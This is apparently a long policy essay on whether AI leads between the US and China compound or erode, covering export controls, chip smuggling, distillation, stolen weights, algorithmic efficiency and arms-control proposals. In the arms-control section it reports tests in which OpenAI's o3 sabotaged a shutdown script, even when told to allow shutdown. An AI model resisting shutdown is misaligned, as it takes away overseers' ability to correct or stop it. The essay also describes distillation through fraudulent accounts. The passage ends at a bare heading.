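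The restrictions on equipment matter most for lithography, the step that uses light to print circuits on silicon. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from making chips denser than "5-nanometre" ones until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production now fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

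Memory is an even tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed), its output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Much of that output depends on foreign parts Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.

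With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory by then and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, or about 99 times as much compute in total. Chinese memory production would grow a great deal by then, but Nvidia's chips would also improve. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

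Peak speed is an imperfect measure of what the chips can do, because running a model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory. Huawei's best 2026 chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's, if it sells for the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 384 in one system, while a comparable Nvidia rack has 72. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

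#### Controls on buying and renting chips

The rules on selling American chips to China have changed several times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip now two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse such exports and introduced case-by-case review. Among other conditions, it limited shipments to China to half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

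Opponents thought this would give away much of the American advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer seem to have arrived, partly because the Chinese government limited imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so China was holding back roughly two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will make in 2026.

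Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, which a rule that the US government released on 16 November aims to stop. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers will need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the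 rule "sets everyone back in China".

#### What the controls have done so far

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats it as evidence that U.S. export controls on chips work. DeepSeek itself said that V4 was three to six months behind the best models and that it didn't have enough chips to offer the larger version to most customers. McGuire says the controls helped the United States gain a lead of about seven months, and that closing the loopholes would extend it to years.

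The shortage of chips is good evidence that the controls limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models, and so how much they can earn from them. It is weaker evidence that the controls limit how good the models are. V4 can handle very long texts with a fraction of the computing its predecessor needed, and McGuire accepts that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with American ones in algorithmic efficiency. A company with few chips has a strong incentive to use them more efficiently, and falling training costs help all followers.

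Chip smuggling is the other main counter-evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first method adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. Combining the two gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's assumptions run from 10% to 80%.

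The median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of China's AI compute but only 3% of the world's. On these figures, smuggling raised China's share of world compute from 5 or 6% to 8 or 9%. Smuggling around the controls therefore added substantially to China's compute but did little to reduce the American advantage in chips. It may matter more for frontier models than this comparison suggests, because a laboratory needs only a small part of a country's compute to train one. The smuggled chips provided about as much compute as the American laboratory xAI had at the time.

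Newer evidence comes from a study, described by The Indian Express, that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally at the time of training. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies might also buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The US government said in May 2026 that such purchases had required a licence since 2023.

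### Talent

Good researchers want to work with other good researchers and to have enough chips to test their ideas. The leading companies can offer both, and can usually pay more. If the people they hire keep them ahead, they can also hire the best of the next generation. Because access to chips helps attract researchers, the talent loop depends partly on the compute loop.

Unlike chips, though, researchers take knowledge with them when they leave. Much of what a laboratory learns is which approaches fail, and someone who changes employers can pass that on in a conversation. The leader then no longer has that knowledge to itself. Schneider and Mittelsteadt made this argument in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* in 2023, pointing out that Chinese companies could offer leading researchers salaries in the millions, or hire them at laboratories in California without asking them to move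 to China. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, began his career in AI at one of those laboratories. Schneider and Mittelsteadt expected this movement of researchers, together with spying and open-source software, to make any lead in algorithms "fleeting at best".

Their forecast about algorithms has held up better than their forecast about chips. They wrote that China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's unless the United States tightened its controls. The United States did tighten them, and three years later Huawei's best chip has about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In algorithms, even McGuire, who wants stricter controls, thinks Chinese laboratories are keeping up. One would expect this difference if knowledge spreads more easily than manufacturing skill, but it doesn't show that researchers carried the knowledge.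 Published papers and open-weights models could also have spread it.

Defenders of the talent loop can reply that each person carries only part of what a team knows. Keeping a hundred thousand chips working on one training run takes many specialists who are used to working together. A rival would have to hire most of a team, or build up the same experience with a large cluster of its own, and a shortage of chips would again slow it down.

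Counts of researchers give some idea of how concentrated talent is. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a count from *The Economist*, based on where people who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, work. In that count, the United States and China are well ahead of other countries. With two large centres of research, it is harder for either to stay ahead just by gathering talent, because each can train people and spread ideas without the other.

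But a count of this kind can't show how much people move, because the totals would be the same whether everyone stayed at home or thousands moved in each direction every year. It also leaves out work that companies keep secret, which probably includes much of what gives a frontier laboratory its lead. A better test would follow researchers who leave a leading laboratory and check whether their new employers improve faster. If AI takes over more of the research, the number of people a laboratory employs will matter less and the number of chips it has will matter more.

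### Which loop has the best evidence

The evidence that leads compound is strongest for compute, largely because people can count chips and revenue. American companies have far more of both, and China is unlikely to close the gap in chips before 2030. Export controls cause part of that gap, though, so not all of it is evidence that success in AI pays for more success.

The weakest part of the compute argument is the step from chips to better models. The American share of 72 per cent is about seven times China's 10 per cent, a difference of 2.8 doublings, and world production of AI compute doubles about every nine months. If national compute grew at that rate and determined how good a country's models were, a rough calculation would put China about 25 months behind. McGuire estimates that it is seven months behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance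 gap between American and Chinese systems had earlier fallen from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, although the United States had the advantage in chips throughout.

The lag may be so much shorter than 25 months for several reasons, each with different implications. American compute is divided among many companies, and much of it doesn't go to frontier laboratories. If that is the main reason, the United States could quickly extend its lead by moving this large reserve into training. If the main reason is that Chinese developers copy American methods and models, more American chips would also give them more to copy. Renting chips abroad may have helped too, and the November 2026 rule will give some indication of how much. If Chinese developers lose that access and their lag stays near seven months, chips matter less to the lead than the compute argument assumes.

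## The case that leads erode through copying, cheaper training and open weights

China's best models are closer to the American ones than its share of the world's chips would suggest. One explanation is that AI knowledge is "leaky", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) put it in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that once one laboratory discovers something, others soon learn it, copy it or work it out. Abiri makes a similar argument, as do Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI*. They all conclude that racing for a lead gains a country less than supporters of racing think, because rivals soon have much the same capability.

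### Published methods and people who move

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

OpenAI was much more secretive about o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 itself revealed the most valuable information, that the approach worked at scale. Before then, a laboratory could spend heavily on a reasoning model and find that the method didn't work. Afterwards, competitors could move their researchers and chips to a method they knew worked.

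Trade-secret law only partly stops researchers from taking what they know to a new employer. It covers confidential information but, as Abiri points out, not general skill and experience. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China. These researchers might take knowledge there, but the figure doesn't measure how many do.

Laboratories now publish much less than they used to. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) compare OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, which described the model's design, data and algorithms, with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which contained almost none of this. They expect advances at the frontier companies to spread mostly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers. The spread of the transformer may therefore be a poor guide to how fast methods spread today.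 The four months between o1 and R1 are better evidence, because OpenAI was already keeping its methods secret.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a company copy what a stronger model does without learning how its developer built it. The company sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the original, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT's developers had BERT's weights, so they could learn more from it than a rival can from a model it can only query over the internet.

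In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Much of the traffic involved coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which produced scores it could use in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, a follower can start copying a new model almost as soon as it comes out.

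OpenAI had sent a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives eleven days earlier. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers now combine distillation with generated data and further training. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, and that at the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

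China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate and says that it distils its own models, but it objects to competitors using fake accounts to distil them. Computer Weekly reports that many people have accused the American companies of training on other people's data without permission.

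To judge how much distillation narrows a lead, fair or not, one needs to know how much of China's progress came from it. Anthropic says the progress of these laboratories depends on it "in significant part". Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, disagrees about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), she attributes much of the model's success to talent, infrastructure and other resources. She also compares distillation, which can raise a model's scores more than its understanding, to teaching students to pass tests.

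The public evidence can't settle this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic's own count also gives some reason for caution, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, though it did more than any other Chinese company to convince people that China was catching up. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT, though a model could also learn that from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web.

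### Stolen and published weights

A rival that stole the leader's weights would have the leader's model at once, without having to imitate it. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level would protect a company against top-priority operations by well-resourced states. People generally put AI companies at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. They add that AI may increasingly provide the expertise needed to steal weights.

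In 2023 an intruder stole internal details of OpenAI's work. This shows that outsiders can get into a leading laboratory, but not that any have taken a frontier model's weights. Stealing the weights would let the thief match the leader only until the leader's next model, unless the thief could steal again or improve the stolen model.

Many developers release their models' weights. Of the foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) released in 2023, 65.7% were open, up from 44.4% in 2022. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, other developers soon built many new models from them. Meta itself released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July.

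A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. If it only sells access, it can close an account, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. But every download of published weights is a complete working copy on a machine the developer does not control. Deleting the original leaves the copies in place, and nobody knows who has them. The licence may forbid some uses, but the developer would have to find the users to enforce it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues therefore describe the spread of published weights as irreversible, which is a problem for any later agreement.

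Open weights let American and Chinese companies learn from each other. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up special teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to make fully downloadable, rivals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW. American companies can study and adapt a downloadable model as easily as Chinese ones can, so the followers who gain most may be in other countries.

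### Why it costs less to match a capability than to reach it first

The leader has to spend compute on attempts that fail. A follower that knew exactly which method to use could skip the experiments and, by the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, save nine-tenths of the compute. No follower knows that much, but even a rough idea of what worked saves some.

Diminishing returns also favour the follower. Suppose each step up in capability takes ten times as much training compute as the one before. A follower one step behind can then reach the leader's present level with a tenth of the compute the leader needs for its next step. *Against racing to AGI* gives this as a reason to doubt that anyone can get very far ahead, though it notes that better algorithms might offset the diminishing returns.

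Abiri cites DeepSeek, which matched o1 after spending about $6 million on training, while American competitors had spent roughly $100 million. He adds that DeepSeek's overall development probably cost much more. Experiments are a large part of development, so the comparison makes DeepSeek's catch-up look cheaper than it was.

A follower can also save money by waiting. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. Part of the saving comes from cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 1.3x a year. The rest comes from algorithmic efficiency, which most researchers think improves much faster.

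#### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

The compute needed for a given capability is usually said to fall by about 3x a year, a figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and mostly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses newer data and estimates about 6x. The highest of the main estimates, 16x to 60x, is for catch-up in particular and comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

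These rates imply very different waits for a follower. If the leader trained its present model with *R* times as much compute as the follower has, and the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of *g* each year, the follower can train a model that matches it after ln *R* / ln *g* years. The table shows the wait for a follower with one tenth of the leader's compute.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed each year | Wait |
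|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, mostly pre-training | 3x | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 6x | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, all stages of training | 10x | 1 year |
| MIRI, catch-up, low figure | 16x | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, catch-up, high figure | 60x | 0.6 years |

The calculation assumes that the follower's compute stays the same and that the follower learns of new methods immediately. If the follower has a fixed dollar budget and chips improve by 1.3x a year, the wait at 3x falls from 2.1 years to 1.7.

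The estimates are less precise than they look in the table. Ho and colleagues assume that capability equals *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures how good the algorithms are. They estimate *k* from families of Llama models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes, then work out how fast *b* has risen. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*), so a small error in *k* changes the result a lot. Two of the families give 4x to 5x a year and the third gives 20x. Their overall range is from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

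MIRI's analysis tracks the models that set a new record for reaching each level of capability with the least compute. This is closer to what a follower does, but it relies on few models. Epoch AI warns that fitting lines to so few points sometimes gives absurd results, such as 30,000x a year. MIRI's estimate for the following year is about 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x. Epoch AI's own 80% range of 2x to 50x corresponds to a wait of seven months to 3.3 years.

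It is also unclear what the rates measure. Developers can tune a cheap model to do well on tests, so it may match an older model's scores without being as useful. Epoch AI also thinks most of the improvement comes from better data, including data generated by other models. If so, some efficiency estimates already include part of the effect of distillation, and treating distillation as a separate advantage for followers would count that part twice. Ho and colleagues avoid some of this problem by leaving out distilled models.

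### The leader gains from the same progress

By the time the follower can train a model as good as today's best, the leader will probably have a better one. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the same spending. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute, the follower has one, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After two years, the follower's one unit is equivalent to nine of the original units, almost as much as the leader started with, but the leader's ten are equivalent to ninety.

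On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.39 points of capability, or roughly two-thirds of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms, which make training cheaper, add about 0.3 points a year to both sides, so by themselves they leave the 0.39-point gap unchanged. They do shorten the time by which the follower trails the leader, because both sides pass through each level more quickly.

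This helps to explain why China seems to be about seven months behind when its share of the world's compute would suggest 25. The 25-month figure counts only the growth of compute. If both countries also improve their algorithms by 3x a year, the same difference in compute produces a lag of about 12 months, and at 6x the lag is about nine. Much of the apparent catching up could therefore be progress that both countries share, which doesn't narrow the capability gap.

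The leader may even gain more than the follower from the same idea, because some algorithms help most at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Epoch AI's summary of their results, switching from an older kind of network to the transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If two developers with those amounts of compute both switched, the larger one's advantage would grow from 30x to about 124x. These experiments used far less compute than frontier training runs, so the effect may differ at that scale.

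The follower catches up where further progress stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a lead in AI now makes almost no difference to that task. Pilz and colleagues expect leads to disappear in such cases, but not in areas like financial trading, where a model's value lies in beating an opponent's and even a small advantage can be worth a lot.

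### Copying requires someone to copy

Arbel and Tokson argue that followers catch up, and that a leader who speeds up often makes them speed up too. Gan's model of diffusion supports this, but also shows why the leader might want to speed up anyway. In his example, a follower six months behind gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower's own research stays the same, the follower eventually doubles its speed as well, because it has more to copy. But by then the capability gap is 2.25 times as large, and the calendar lag has risen from six months to 6.75. The catch-up time has risen from 12 months to about 17, because the follower now depends even more on the leader.

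A follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone, so it needs ideas of its own. Arbel and Tokson think Chinese laboratories have them. They think o1 shifted the competition from compute towards algorithms, where those laboratories could innovate. They also doubt that automated AI research would make a lead permanent, because competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. That is plausible if the acceleration from automated research ends, but the leader could exploit its wide lead in the meantime.

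Some leads in technology have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, which depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skill that people can't pass on in a paper. They contrast these with AI, but AI depends on chips made with those same machines. The American lead in chips may take much longer to erode than the lead in knowledge, which can leak in months.

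A follower that has copied a model still needs chips to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's chips, the follower can run only about a tenth as many copies. Abiri reports that the cost of running a model fell by a factor of about 280 in the two years to October 2024, from $20 to seven cents per million tokens (pieces of text). Many more countries can therefore afford a given amount of AI work. But if the leader's costs fall at the same rate, it can still run ten times as many copies as the follower.

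A laboratory can also withhold its best models. Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, and if it is kept secret, they don't learn that it's possible. Withholding doesn't prevent theft or stop employees from leaving, and the laboratory gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. It might accept that loss if the model was more valuable for its own research than as a product. Followers would then have less to copy just as the leader was speeding up, so the four months DeepSeek took to match o1, which OpenAI had released, would be a poor guide to how soon they could catch up.

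## What the different sides conclude about arms control

People who agree about how AI leads behave can still disagree about whether to limit AI. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to speed up so much that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and he sees this as a reason for the United States to race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same acceleration but treats it as a reason to stop before anyone builds AI that can do AI research. People who believe that leads erode also disagree. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country gains little by racing because knowledge spreads, while Koonin (2026) concludes in *Regulating AI Development* that no treaty could contain the technology for the same reason.

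How long a lead lasts affects both what a country gives up by accepting limits and what those limits achieve. If leads compound, the leader gives up more by stopping, but racing is also more dangerous. The follower may face permanent domination, so it has a reason to steal from the leader or attack it while it still can, and both sides have little time to test the systems they build. If leads erode, the leader gives up less, but an agreement needs more members because countries further behind will catch up too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

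### Keeping the lead and refusing limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against any agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They say China favours international limits because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them and so gains if everyone else slows down. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty against American companies and the Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies can ignore it, so an agreement with equal terms would bind only the American side. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other signatories knew about but lacked the political will to punish, and with the Soviet Union's record on nuclear treaties.

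Dodge and Hochberg also think that arms control is the wrong tool for AI. It works by counting and capping weapons, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They think countries really compete over inputs such as chips, lithography machines, talent and electricity. The United States and its allies control several of these, and Dodge and Hochberg want them to deny these inputs to China as completely as possible while developing AI as fast as they can.

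This position doesn't require a permanent lead. The paper cites estimates that control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and predicts the longer figure if policy is good. According to the paper, Claude largely wrote the section containing these estimates. If the advantage halved at that rate, between a quarter and a half of it would remain after ten years. Refusing limits would therefore give the United States time, and the value of refusing would depend on how it used that time.

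Their evidence on smuggling also counts against their own policy. They mention three men whom Singapore charged over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They take these cases as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but the policy they prefer depends on controlling the same chips. They could reply that export controls only need to slow China down, whereas a single large secret project could defeat a treaty. That distinction is fair, but a treaty might also give inspectors access that export-control officials don't have.

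Other writers read the history of arms control differently. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the nuclear regime imperfect but "remarkably successful", because few countries acquired nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That regime included alliances, deterrence and export controls as well as treaties, so we can't credit the treaties with all of its success. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes American hawks who worry about AI safety and think the US can make deals with China as it did with the Soviet Union, even if relations stay hostile.

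The case for outrunning China is weakest on dangers that come from AI itself. Dodge and Hochberg report tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. But keeping chips from China does nothing to control American systems, and developing those systems as quickly as possible leaves less time to make them safe. The historian Niall Ferguson points out in a Hoover Institution paper that there are two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. If the United States outran China, the race between companies would continue. According to Koonin's summary, Ferguson (2026) wants an early détente built on AI arms control.

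### Stopping or slowing down together

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a halt that could last for decades. They think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above a certain size, track AI chips and prohibit research aimed at more capable general AI. They expect most other countries to join, some under pressure. If sanctions failed to stop a project outside the agreement, members could disrupt it by other means.

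They dislike the research ban but consider it necessary, because the algorithmic progress that helps followers catch up would also undermine the agreement. At the 3x yearly improvement they assume, a capability that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 333 in a year and only one or two in six years. Inspectors can't watch every office computer the way they can watch large data centres.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI's draft agreement would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres. Existing chips would keep running, so a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose not to require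 this, in order to preserve the safe uses of current AI. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Plan A is less restrictive. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries keep developing stronger AI under joint supervision until a pause in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in this scenario, so even the slow version involves enormous change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said that people need to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency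 would be nice* describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal that lets each country take time over safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

The two proposals differ on when to stop. MIRI wants to halt before anyone has AI that can automate AI research, because after that point inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as which new ones they train. Under Plan A, the pause would come when AI is already at the level of top human experts. This would give both countries more of the benefits of AI and better tools for safety research, but a country that cheated would also have much more capable systems to misuse.

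Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, doubts that countries would keep to either agreement. In his view, states keep agreements when they give up little by doing so and break them when they would have to give up more, as happened with the Kyoto and Paris agreements on climate change. An AI agreement would become harder to keep as AI became more useful in war. It would also deny doctors, farmers and software developers tools they want, so domestic opposition would be much broader than it ever was to nuclear arms control.

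The comparison with climate change may be too pessimistic in one respect. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a country that builds it is likely to destroy itself along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, though it would still want to know that others had stopped. But if it thought the risk was small and the military advantage large, Koonin's reasoning would apply in full. The prospects for mutual limits depend heavily on how dangerous governments think AI is, and the American and Chinese governments may disagree about that.

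### Limiting only some things

Koonin thinks countries can regulate the use of AI within their borders, but that nobody can restrain its development worldwide, because the methods are public, the chips are for sale, and a training run looks much like any other computing. He would limit international agreements to a few applications that do great harm and have few benefits. His candidates are weapons that kill with no real human control, AI used to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI used to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons.

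His model is screening orders for synthetic DNA. DNA manufacturers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. This interferes little with legitimate research and works at a point where someone has to produce a physical object. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also focus on applications. They call regulating military AI a pressing near-term concern and want AI researchers to work on it with diplomats and military leaders.

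Although Koonin expects capable AI to spread, he wants the United States to stay ahead. He prefers that the leading developers be companies that answer to courts and voters, and he regards rules that slow only Western developers as "strategic abdication". His position on development is close to Dodge and Hochberg's, but he is open to agreements on a few uses.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a different narrow measure, in which the United States and China would each announce in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop or slow down. The measure is meant to prevent surprise, so that a government doesn't have to start an expensive emergency programme because of a rumour. Daley thinks this bargain is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will become durable. If a large enough lead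 brings a lasting monopoly, the leader has no reason to warn the other side.

Uncertainty about whether its lead will last may not be enough on its own to persuade the leader to trade secrecy for mutual warning. Suppose the leader expects to gain ten times as much from secrecy if its lead lasts as from mutual warning if it doesn't. It would then benefit from the trade only if it put the chance of a lasting lead below one in eleven. If the possible gain from a lasting lead is very large, even a leader that thinks its rivals will probably catch up may refuse.

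MIRI objects to milder plans mainly because they don't prevent superintelligence. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't stop a company from training a far more capable general model, and MIRI doubts that defensive technology can always keep up with new forms of attack. Warnings are also useful only to a country that can respond to them. If China learned that an American company was about to start a huge training run, it might have no good option except a larger run of its own. Exchanging warnings could then make the race more predictable without slowing it.

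Koonin's candidates also don't entirely escape the problem he sees in broader treaties, which is that training a dangerous AI system looks from the outside like training a commercial one. DNA screening avoids this problem by checking the product instead of the model, but an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command systems involves no comparable product to check. Governments might still comply with a ban on such attacks because each fears the consequences of an attack.

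### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely more on threats than on promises. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The strategy also calls for states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some transparency into them.

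The argument depends on leads compounding. A follower that expected to catch up within a year would have little reason to risk a war by attacking a data centre, but one that expected permanent domination might think the risk worthwhile. If the threat worked, a lead would be worth less to the leader, because trying to exploit it would provoke an attack. No government would have to trust another or persuade its legislature to ratify a treaty.

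The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses, however. A nuclear state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas here a state has to act against preparations that it may not understand. Koonin argues that a data centre training a frontier model differs only in degree from one doing ordinary commercial work. If he is right, a government could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It could also attack too late, because copying a model's weights takes seconds and a copy may survive after the building where the model was trained is destroyed.

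The threat may not be equally strong on both sides either. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so China would probably have to disable many more data centres to stop the American programme than the United States would to stop China's. Scher and colleagues count incentives to strike first among the ways advanced AI could start a war. Their agreement also allows members to disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort, but members would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden and would have inspectors to help establish the facts.

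### Slowing down while staying ahead

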